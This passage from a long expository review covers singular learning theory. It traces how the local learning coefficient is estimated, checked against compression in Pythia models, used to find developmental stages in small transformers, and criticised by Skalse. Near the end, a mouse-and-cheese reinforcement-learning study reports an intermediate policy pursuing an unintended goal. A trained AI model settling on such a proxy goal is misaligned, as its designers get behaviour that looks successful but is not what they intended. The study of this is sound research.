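They concluded that the estimator recovers the true coefficient at every size. It also did so when they first trained the networks with SGD instead of starting from weights they knew to be perfect. However, they show the relative errors only in plots and give no average or worst case, so it is hard to say how accurate the estimates are. Some runs also failed because the sampler became unstable.

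The comparison is also imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the LLC at one of them. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

Two smaller experiments tested whether the estimate depends on the sampling method or on the scale of the weights. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, SGLD and MALA gave nearly identical estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, although SGLD used small batches and MALA used all the data at every step. The other experiment rescaled two neighbouring layers, making the weights in one larger and those in the next smaller so that the network's outputs stayed the same. Such rescaling can change older measures of flatness by any amount. The LLC estimate stayed constant, within statistical error,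 over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but the experimenters had to adjust the step sizes by hand using the known rescaling factor.

Linear networks lack the nonlinear steps that make deep learning useful. Exact LLCs for nonlinear networks are known only in very small cases, such as the pentagon and hexagon that Chen and colleagues analysed in a network with 18 parameters. Furman and Lau acknowledged that checking the estimator's accuracy on large nonlinear networks would require substantial new mathematics.

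In such networks, researchers can check whether the estimate moves in a sensible direction. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a method that carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on test images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so researchers could not have used it to tell those runs apart. These results suggest that the estimator responds to a real property of nonlinear networks, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate.

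The sampler also lacks a theoretical guarantee. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing proofs that SGLD reaches the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the slope of the landscape grows with distance, and that deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed it. Mathematicians have proved that a close relative of SGLD, which uses all the data at every step, diverges when slopes grow this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore argue for testing samplers only on how well they explore the neighbourhood of a solution. Experiments show that samplers work there, though nobody has yet explained why.

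One benchmark used deep linear networks with known LLCs to compare five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that borrows from the training algorithm RMSProp. This version tracks how large each weight's gradients have been and takes smaller steps for weights with large gradients, so a single step size doesn't have to suit the whole network.

### From millions to billions of parameters

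In an early 2025 progress report, Timaeus said it had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. Timaeus found that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, whereas it had worried that larger models would need prohibitively many. A few hundred samples, spread over a handful of separate runs called chains, were often enough for consistent measurements. Adapting step sizes as in RMSProp had improved the results and made them less sensitive to the settings.

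The report named no paper that outsiders could use to check the billion-parameter claim. At the time, the published tests against known values covered only linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The language model in Lau and colleagues' paper had 3.4 million parameters.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, October 2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia language models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each estimate used four chains of RMSProp-style steps, with 200 steps per chain for models below a billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. That makes 400 to 800 samples per estimate, in line with Timaeus's description. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

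So the method runs at this scale with little compute, but that doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. Furman and Lau ran the sampler for 50,000 steps on their linear networks of 100 million parameters and discarded the first 45,000. On the largest Pythia model, which is almost 70 times the size, the sampler ran for 100 steps per chain. Chains that all stop too early may agree on the same low value, so consistent results from short chains are not necessarily correct.

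### Why the values work only as comparisons

The Pythia estimates are in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. They also had to depart from the theory, because the prescribed inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, did not give stable estimates. They set nβ, the number of examples times the inverse temperature, to 30, whereas the theoretical value for a million examples would be about 72,400. They cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that the temperature controls how much detail of the landscape the sampler can pick up, but say that nobody fully understands how it affects the estimates.

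The spring can distort the estimate too. A direction in which the loss rises as w² contributes 1/2 to the true LLC. With the Pythia settings, where nβ is 30 and γ is 300, the estimate would be 1/12 even with a perfect sampler, because the spring keeps the weight much closer to its starting value than the loss alone would. If the loss rises ten times as steeply, the true contribution is still 1/2, but the estimate rises to 1/3. In the larger linear-network tests, nβ was about 72,400 and γ was 1, so the estimate would be almost exactly 1/2 at either steepness.

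Lau and colleagues point out that if the samples follow a bell curve around w\*, the average excess loss is roughly proportional to the total curvature of the landscape, an older measure of flatness. A very stiff spring produces samples of this kind, so the estimator then mostly measures curvature, which SLT was supposed to improve on. How far this affects the Pythia results depends on the curvature of those networks, which Urdshals and colleagues do not report.

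For these reasons, researchers compare estimates made with identical settings and put little weight on the absolute values. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, changing one training choice at a time. Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints of a single model, on the hypothesis that the temperature does not confound such comparisons. The spring also calls for caution because, by the calculation above, a network's estimated LLC can rise if its landscape becomes steeper during training, even when the true LLC has not changed.

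The estimator also assumes that w\* is a local minimum, but training seldom ends exactly at one, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may be far from one. The sampler can then find settings with a lower loss than its starting point, and the estimate comes out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives this warning for networks trained to satisfy physical equations. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to systems that learn from rewards, and its argument that the result approximates the true LLC likewise applies near a local minimum.

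Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards the starting weights can get rid of negative values, but they may also stop the sampler from exploring properly. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs by hand and reported that there were too few to change the curves. When Furman and Lau followed linear networks through training, they replaced the correct answers with the network's current outputs, which made the current weights a perfect solution. This avoids the problem, but it measures the complexity of what the network is currently computing rather than the landscape it is training on.

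### Compression as a check

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues chose another quantity that should vary with it, compressibility. If many nearby settings of a network's weights work almost as well, the weights should be storable at lower precision without much damage. Timaeus also had a security reason to study compressibility, because a model that compresses well is easier to steal.

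The theoretical link comes from the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by the length of the message needed to transmit data with it. The sender first describes the model, then sends the data in a code based on the model's predictions. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but shortens the rest of the message. Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only about λ log n, the same complexity term as in the free energy. Their proof requires independent examples and a model that can reproduce the true distribution exactly, among other conditions.

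A looser argument connects this to quantisation, the practice of rounding weights to a limited set of values. To keep the loss within ε of its minimum (ε is now a tolerance, no longer a step size), each of the d weights needs roughly

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A network with a higher λ should therefore need finer rounding. But for a network with billions of weights and an LLC in the hundreds, the formula gives far less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while storing a weight with only two possible values takes one bit. At these settings, the formula can predict the direction of the relationship but not its size.

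Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight of a Pythia checkpoint to one of a set of evenly spaced values, choosing the range that did the least damage. They looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and repeated this for checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to have become unstable.

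Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding. The researchers selected ranges of checkpoints for each model and fitted straight lines to those points only. The lines accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation within those ranges (R² ≥ 0.98). Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

The results were less tidy for other ways of damaging or shrinking a network:

- When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model went flat late in training.
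- Noise in proportion to the size of each weight gave the expected pattern. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated one, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
- Removing attention heads at random gave curves so jagged that the researchers did not compare them with the LLC.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they look, because the LLC estimate and the required precision both rise during training. In all but the three smallest models, the LLC estimate climbs smoothly with the number of training steps, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the required precision against training steps gives much the same picture as plotting it against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit nearly as well. A harder test would compare networks at the same point in training that differ in complexity for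 some other reason. Still, the close match with an independent measurement rules out the possibility that short chains on large models produced mostly noise.

Urdshals and colleagues worked at Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the project, so their study was not an outside check. The tests on linear networks also came from people in or close to Timaeus. Ji and colleagues' 2026 work on Pythia-1B addresses a different question, whether the coefficient follows known mechanisms. Other researchers have proposed new ways to estimate the coefficient in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) and *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026). An outside group could repeat the compression study fairly easily because the Pythia checkpoints are public and the paper lists its sampler settings.

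## Do networks develop in stages? The experiments from 2023 to 2026

The compression study compared LLC estimates from different points in training but did not examine what had formed inside the network between those points. Developmental interpretability depends on knowing this, because a bend in the LLC curve is useful only if it marks a real change in how the network works. Timaeus and its collaborators looked for such changes in half a dozen small networks, beginning with one whose solutions they could derive by hand.

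### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

The toy network that compresses six numbers into two has twelve weights and six biases. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, only one of the six inputs is above zero at a time. The network uses its weights to compress the inputs, uses the same weights to turn the two resulting numbers back into six, adds the biases and replaces negative results with zero. The network is simple enough that the researchers could derive an exact formula for the loss. They used it to find critical points, which are places where the loss landscape is level. Training slows near a critical point, so the loss stays almost flat before it drops again.

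They described 18 families of critical points: one hexagon, two kinds of pentagon and fifteen kinds of square. The variants differ in their biases. With the plain pentagon, the network outputs zero for the input it leaves out. With the other pentagon, it outputs that input's average value, 1/12, because the input is above zero one time in six and then averages one half. This constant output lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618. It also fixes three parameters that could otherwise vary, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

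Chen and colleagues then trained the network in the ordinary way. They started some runs near a square, so that training would pass through several poor solutions, and another 400 from random samples of the posterior given 100 examples. The loss repeatedly levelled off at the values they had calculated for their critical points. Each time it dropped, the LLC estimate rose. Some of the estimates for the most singular squares were negative, and for those only the order is meaningful.

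These drops are dynamical transitions. Chen and colleagues expected each one to reflect a switch in the posterior, which they called its Bayesian antecedent. Since a dynamical transition lowers the loss, the main requirement for an antecedent is that λ rises. If λ fell too, the later solution would have the lower free energy at every sample size (ignoring smaller terms), so the posterior would never switch to it from the earlier one. They observed eight dynamical transitions. Their analysis suggested an antecedent for six and was inconclusive for the other two, both of which were between kinds of square.

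An antecedent in this sense can be weak. Chen and colleagues count a switch between any two solutions, even when the posterior favours a third over both. In training, they saw networks move from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with the constant guess. That second pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so the posterior favours the hexagon over it at every sample size, again leaving out the smaller terms. The hexagon was probably too hard for SGD to reach, since a shift in the posterior from one region of the landscape to another doesn't guarantee that SGD can make the same move.

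### What counts as a phase transition

The study came out in October 2023, the month Timaeus launched, and commenters under the launch announcement soon questioned how far its findings extended. One asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions happen in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves are S-shaped, flat at first, then steep, then flat again, but a phase transition in physics involves a change in which state minimises some kind of energy. The commenter knew of no clear case of that in a realistic network. Even the sudden appearance of induction heads might only mean that several components have to improve together.

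The network with two weights in a row shows how that can happen. Suppose the correct output equals the input, so training must bring the product of the weights to 1, and both weights start at 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither moves much while both are tiny. As each weight grows, it speeds up the other, and the loss falls quickly until the product gets close to 1. The resulting loss curve is S-shaped, and these gradients explain it without a posterior or competition between minima.

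A researcher on the toy-network study replied that a link to Bayesian transitions was easier to establish than the commenter might think. With enough data, the only real requirement for a Bayesian transition is that λ be higher after the change than before it, and researchers can estimate λ on both sides. The researcher accepted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but thought it reasonable to be confident that they exist. The commenter then guessed that a Bayesian transition would also be easy to prove for the simplest S-curves, and the researcher agreed.

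By the end, the two largely agreed about what might be true. The commenter's point about evidence still holds, because the cause of an S-shaped curve can't be determined from its shape alone. The proposed check is also lenient, because a rise in λ shows only that a Bayesian transition between the two solutions could exist, not that it is related to how training got from one to the other.

### Five stages in a language model

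The next experiment used real text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model had about 3 million parameters, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Other researchers had already shown that models of this design form the induction circuit, so there was at least one known structure for the method to detect.

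Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the LLC alone, then looked for what had changed in each stage. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary between stages is a point where the slope is zero, or comes close to zero before growing again. The idea is based on how the posterior behaves, staying near one solution for a while and then moving to another. They expected larger networks to change more gradually, but still with brief pauses between changes.

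The procedure gave five stages for the language model.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token most often follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two heads in the second layer became induction heads |
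| LM5 | from 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Separate measurements support these descriptions. Near the end of LM1, for instance, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. Setting the information about position to zero made almost no difference until LM2 began, but after that it made the predictions worse. In LM2 the model also got better at completing words such as "Linux" and "Python", which its small vocabulary splits into pieces. By the end of LM4, given the opening of a Harry Potter book, it could predict the later pieces of "Dursley" once the name had appeared. This is an example of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

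The stages match the structures well but not exactly. The heads that would make up the induction circuit had already started to work together in LM2, before the researchers could measure any effect on the model's attention or output. The heads that attend to the previous token kept developing through LM4. A stage therefore marks when a structure becomes prominent, though the structure may have begun to form earlier.

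The division held up when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run, while LM5 split into further stages in three of them. A one-layer model fits the division less well. At step 900 it went through the same changes as the two-layer model, but its LLC curve had an extra boundary at about step 400 and fell between there and step 900. The same changes can evidently occur with a different LLC curve, though the researchers did not look closely into the reason.

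The position of the boundaries also depends on how often researchers save checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, whether they measure time on a logarithmic scale, and how small a slope they count as zero. Once these choices are fixed, a program can find the stages without human judgement. A stricter test would check how well randomly placed boundaries match the same measurements.

### A regression model that became simpler

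The second network was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs of x and y, where x is a short list of numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights in the sum are new for every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
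| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The network learned to predict about zero, the best guess without looking at the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

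A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through the network. When one of its weights becomes zero, some later weights can take any value without affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that this explains part of the steep fall in the LLC during LR3 and LR4. They had not used weight decay or any other explicit method of pushing weights towards zero, so the weights' tendency to reach zero came from the training process or the architecture.

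Two of the regression model's four boundaries are also clear in its loss curve, which bends at the end of LR1 and again at the end of LR2. The later two are not obvious there, nor are the language model's boundaries in its own loss curve. Hessian-based measures of curvature did worse than the LLC, revealing only one of the regression model's boundaries. For part of LR2, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. The comparison supports the claim that the LLC estimate carries information that older measures miss.

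The stages in which the LLC falls are a problem for the theory, however. A change that lowers both loss and λ cannot have an ordinary Bayesian antecedent, because the later solution would have had the lower free energy from the start. In the language model, this applies to LM3, where the induction circuit begins to form. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that a lower λ does reduce the free energy, so a drift towards simpler solutions is broadly consistent with the formula. But they acknowledged that a Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution first, and they left a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

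They also did not claim that changes in the landscape cause structures to form. They wrote that establishing this would need theoretical progress on how SGD relates to Bayesian learning. The word "Drives" in the paper's title implies more than its text does, and a later title replaces it with "and".

### One curve for each attention head

A single LLC for the whole network can reveal that something is changing but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. For a weight-refined LLC they let only the weights of one component vary and held the rest of the network still. For a data-refined LLC they measured the loss on a different kind of text from the training data. They could also do both at once:

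λ(w\*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ] as ε → 0

Here V is the chosen set of weights, q′ is the chosen kind of data, and vol(ε) is the volume of settings of V near the trained ones that keep the loss on q′ within ε of its current value. Like the ordinary learning coefficient, the result is measured in bits per halving of the tolerance. To estimate it, the researchers ran the same sampler as before but let it move only the chosen weights.

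Wang and colleagues went back to the two-layer language model and drew a separate weight-refined curve for every attention head. The curves looked alike early in training and later spread apart. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the shapes of the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Heads that attend to the previous token clustered together, as did induction heads. Most of the others were what the researchers call multigram heads, which memorise combinations of tokens that often occur together, sometimes with gaps between them.

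The values also made sense. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low refined LLCs, and heads that had memorised more combinations ended with higher ones. A measure of complexity should show this difference, because memorising a long list takes more information than following a rule. One weakness is that "multigram head" is partly a leftover category. The researchers put a head there if it fit none of the other types, reasoning that removing such heads tends to damage the prediction of multigrams.

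At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs, but when Wang and colleagues measured them on computer code, one had a clearly higher value. They therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

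### How the multigram circuit came to light

The most interesting result was a structure that nobody had identified before. A head in a one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams alone, but more complex ones, such as nested brackets, may need heads in two layers to work together. Wang and colleagues reasoned that such cooperation, if it developed, might displace some of the simple multigrams the heads had memorised earlier.

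To look for this, they used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only simple multigrams. On this data the heads' refined LLCs followed the same course as on ordinary text until around LM3, when the two sets of curves diverged. The multigram heads in the first layer were among those with the largest relative decline. This was unexpected, because disabling those heads harmed multigram prediction throughout training. The researchers suspected that these heads had stopped predicting multigrams on their own and had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer.

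Three other observations fit this explanation:

- Disabling one of the first-layer heads at step 8,500 damaged one set of multigrams, while disabling it at the end of training damaged bracket matching, which is also the speciality of a head in the second layer.
- The researchers disrupted only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head. This began to hurt the prediction of nested brackets at about the time they had expected the heads to change roles. For brackets that were not nested, it had little effect by the end of training.
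- A measure of how much the later heads read from the earlier ones rose during LM4 for all the multigram heads together.

This supports the method more strongly than finding the induction circuit did. Researchers already knew about the induction circuit and could choose measurements that would reveal it. Here the refined LLC pointed to heads that had changed in a way nobody had predicted in detail, and an intervention then supported the explanation. Working out what had changed still took a good deal of ordinary mechanistic interpretability. The network was also very small by the standards of 2024, and Wang and colleagues trusted the order of their refined LLCs more than the values. Even so, the work moved Timaeus from finding when a structure forms to finding where, and later studies tried to trace stages to individual training examples.

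### A general rule that gives way to a memorised one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these experiments to compare two known solutions in a transformer and test whether free energy explains the order in which they appear. The researchers trained a network of 2.65 million parameters on another regression problem, with 16 pairs of x and y in each sequence. This time the coefficients that turn x into y came from a fixed list of M possibilities, called tasks. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and the researchers also trained a network with an unlimited supply of tasks.

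There are two good ways to solve this problem. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the examples in the sequence and works for any task. If X holds the inputs seen so far, Y the outputs and σ² is the variance of the noise, its estimate is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

The other way is to memorise the list. A network that has memorised all M tasks can average them, giving most weight to those that best fit the examples. This is the most accurate predictor possible on the training data, but it does badly on tasks that are not on the list. As M grows, the list covers the possible tasks more densely and the advantage over ridge regression shrinks.

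The number of tasks determined which method a network ended up with. Fully trained networks behaved as if they had memorised the list when it had 128 tasks or fewer, and like ridge regression when it had 362 or more. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up somewhere in between. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose again. Other researchers had already noticed this temporary generalisation.

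Carroll and colleagues tracked it by recording every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, and plotting the two directions in which the predictions varied most. With few tasks, the paths went straight to the memorised solution. As the number of tasks rose, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. These two directions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so the plot leaves out much of what happened. But the researchers gave the method no information about either solution, and it still distinguished them.

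Free energy offers an explanation. With an intermediate number of tasks, ridge regression has a higher loss than the memorised solution but should also have a lower λ, because the network doesn't have to store a list of tasks. Ridge regression therefore wins at first, like solution A in the earlier numerical example, and the memorised solution later overtakes it, like solution B. With more tasks, the difference in loss is smaller, which delays the switch, perhaps until after training has ended. With very few tasks, the memorised solution is both simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression never has an advantage.

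To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the fully trained networks, using those trained on many tasks for ridge regression and those trained on few for memorisation. As predicted, the LLC of the memorised solution rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalisation began. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which surprised them, since a longer list of tasks should take more information to store. They suggested that the networks might have learned the list only approximately.

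The explanation accounts for both why ridge regression appears and why it later disappears. A preference for simple solutions would explain only why it appears, and a preference for accuracy would explain only why it disappears. The measurements are indirect, though, because the value for ridge regression came from networks that had finished training at that solution. A network that only passes near it during training may be in a different part of the landscape.

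The theory predicts that with enough data the posterior should always end up at the memorised solution, because that solution has the lower loss for any finite list of tasks. But the networks trained on many tasks stayed at ridge regression until training stopped. They may have lacked the capacity to store the list or needed more training, or SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here. Carroll and colleagues investigated but reached no firm conclusion.

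### Sorting lists

A smaller study from January 2025, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, focused on the falling LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. It learned to sort within about a hundred steps, while the LLC rose. For a while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Then they divided the range between them, and the LLC fell. A weaker form of this division appeared without weight decay, which suggests that networks tend to some extent towards simpler arrangements even without it.

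The training data affected the final arrangement. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads first divided the range but later stopped doing so. One head ended up copying every number, while the other slightly corrected it. This network was simpler than the original, with a much lower LLC, but it was also more specialised and made larger errors on lists with ordinary gaps.

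Two details complicate the link between the LLC and these structures. The LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head, which could not divide the range between heads, so that division cannot be the only cause of a decline. The researchers set the boundaries of their stages partly by eye, using the weights of the heads as well as the curves. They noted that a rule based only on the high and low points of the curves would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap.

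### A mouse, a cheese and a corner

By January 2026, researchers at Timaeus and Oxford had extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for its actions instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the best reward possible. The proof requires a condition that holds, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent a best policy. The researchers used the formula to predict that training would pass through plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

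They tested this in a simulated grid of 11 by 11 squares, where a mouse has to find a cheese. In the main experiment the cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise in a random square. There are only 14,520 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and check what the network would do in each one.

The mouse typically learned in three phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the top-left corner but passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimates varied considerably between runs (the standard deviation in the third phase was 85), but their order was as predicted.

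For these runs, the researchers chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle phase in some or all runs. Within the last phase, the LLC gradually fell again while the behaviour stayed much the same, which may mean the network was finding a simpler way to produce that behaviour.

The middle phase is relevant to safety because a mouse that heads for the corner often looks successful. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have had a goal that its designers probably didn't intend. The researchers argue that a learner can favour a simple policy with the wrong goal over a better but more complex one until it has seen enough data. The theorem supports this for their idealised learner. Nobody has worked out how that learner relates to SGD, so extending the argument to SGD remains an analogy, though the experiment is consistent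 with it.

### From "phase transitions" to "developmental stages"

Timaeus assessed its founders' hypothesis in its progress report of February 2024, long before most of these results were in. It wrote that it had started to speak of "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions, because the changes it had found in the language model and the first regression model were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The induction circuit took shape over more than 10,000 steps, and LR4 alone lasted nearly 200,000.

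This correction did not undermine the mathematics. A Bayesian phase transition has no duration in training steps, so SLT had never predicted that the changes would be quick. The correction was a bigger problem for the original agenda, because both its opening claim and Wentworth's argument for its value to safety were about sudden changes. People have plenty of time to notice a change that takes 200,000 steps, provided they are measuring the right thing.

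The new claim is also easier to satisfy. Nearly any curve has places where its slope is close to zero, so nearly any training run can be divided into stages. The stages are meaningful only if they match what forms inside the network, and the evidence that they do is mixed. They matched the largest changes in the language model well, and the curves for individual heads led to the discovery of a previously unknown circuit. But the one-layer model went through the same development with different boundaries, and the boundary rule would have missed a stage in the list-sorting network.

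Timaeus expected only some structure to form in stages, but enough of the important structure to make developmental interpretability viable. Its announcement that the agenda's basic premises were validated was too strong for evidence from a toy network and two small transformers. Later experiments strengthened the case that the LLC tracks real changes, but gave much less support to the stronger claim that a Bayesian transition underlies each change. Researchers have directly compared such a transition with samples from the posterior only in the toy network, where SGD did not follow the transition. The ridge regression study comes closest to this comparison in a transformer, and its networks trained on many tasks kept a solution that the posterior would eventually have shifted away from.

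These results weakened the founding hypothesis as a claim about phase transitions, but the method that grew out of it did better. The results also suggest a different reason for safety researchers to care about these changes, which is that some are hidden, whether or not they are sudden. During LR3 and LR4, the regression model got worse on unusual sequences but kept improving on typical ones, so its average loss kept falling. The LLC had turned from rising to falling, which would have been a reason to look more closely, but it would not have shown that researchers needed to test large inputs.

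## The dispute over whether the theory describes trained networks

The stage experiments tested how well the LLC tracks training. Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection on 19 November 2023, within about a month of Timaeus's launch. Skalse was an alignment researcher who had studied why neural networks generalise and had attended that summer's SLT workshop. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argued that the theory does not explain why networks do well on data they were not trained on, and that its significance was "somewhat over-hyped".

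### The case against SLT as an explanation

Skalse compared a polynomial with 500,000 adjustable coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, to a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The polynomial should by default predict new points very badly, but the network classifies new images well. Redundant parameters can't explain the difference, because the same network can often learn random labels too, so it can express many functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Something must make training favour simple functions, and Skalse wanted a theory that explains what it is.

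Skalse accepted Watanabe's theorems but objected that they concern unlimited data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions for any well-behaved learner. The open question is how networks generalise from small datasets, where the learner's biases determine which of the many functions that fit the data it favours. For a Bayesian learner, those biases come from its prior and its parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the parameters the function it computes. Watanabe's general theorems hold for nearly any prior and any analytic map, so they cannot explain what distinguishes neural networks from learners that generalise badly. Skalse called the theory's guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it covers average performance on problems drawn from the learner's own prior, without establishing that real problems resemble them.

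He also denied that a low λ has to mean a simple function. His example was a learner with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, then the constant 1, x² and x⁴ all fit. Skalse argued that x⁴ is the more complicated function but has the lower λ, because its long product of parameters can change in more ways without affecting the output.

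The example does not work as stated. If the learner sees enough different inputs to tell the polynomials apart, each of the five coefficients must take one particular value, and each contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not that value is zero. When it is zero, the loss behaves like the square of a product, as in the cross from the two-weight network, and when it is not, it fixes one smooth combination of parameters. So λ is 5/2 for all of these polynomials, and the smaller log log n term slightly favours the constant over x⁴. Murfet wrote in the comments that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ. Skalse's general point is still correct, and Lau and colleagues constructed a sound example of it, a lookup table with a lower λ than a function that returns its input unchanged.

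### What each side conceded

On the general point, Murfet replied that Skalse's idea of simplicity was close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. λ instead measures how much information it takes to make an almost correct setting of the parameters a little more correct. Murfet thought the two measures were related but agreed that they could diverge.

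Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far too many parameters by classical standards can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, subject to open questions about finite data and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular do generalise on the data people care about. He wrote that existing results were "far from resolving" this, because almost none of them were about neural networks specifically. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he could not have described it better.

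Murfet still saw some progress on the harder part. For one measure of prediction error, Watanabe's theory gives

error ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. Anyone who wants to know why networks generalise can therefore ask why these three numbers are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a relevant and non-trivial reduction, but expected to learn more from studying the parameter-function map.

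Murfet also conceded that the group's public writing had misled people. Hoogland's introductory post equated complex singularities with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. Liam Carroll had called one of his own posts *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. At the Berkeley meeting, Murfet had met people who believed SLT had solved the harder part. He now saw its value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Carroll defended his title as ambiguous, and suggested Skalse should have called his post a criticism of the theory's proponents.

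Skalse also conceded that his polynomial learner was "definitely pathological" and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. He thought SLT might explain sudden changes during training. The remaining question was whether anyone could derive the link between λ and simplicity instead of assuming it. One commenter sketched a derivation: if a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and the learner has four, the spare neuron gives the best solutions extra freedom and lowers λ. Skalse objected that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network.

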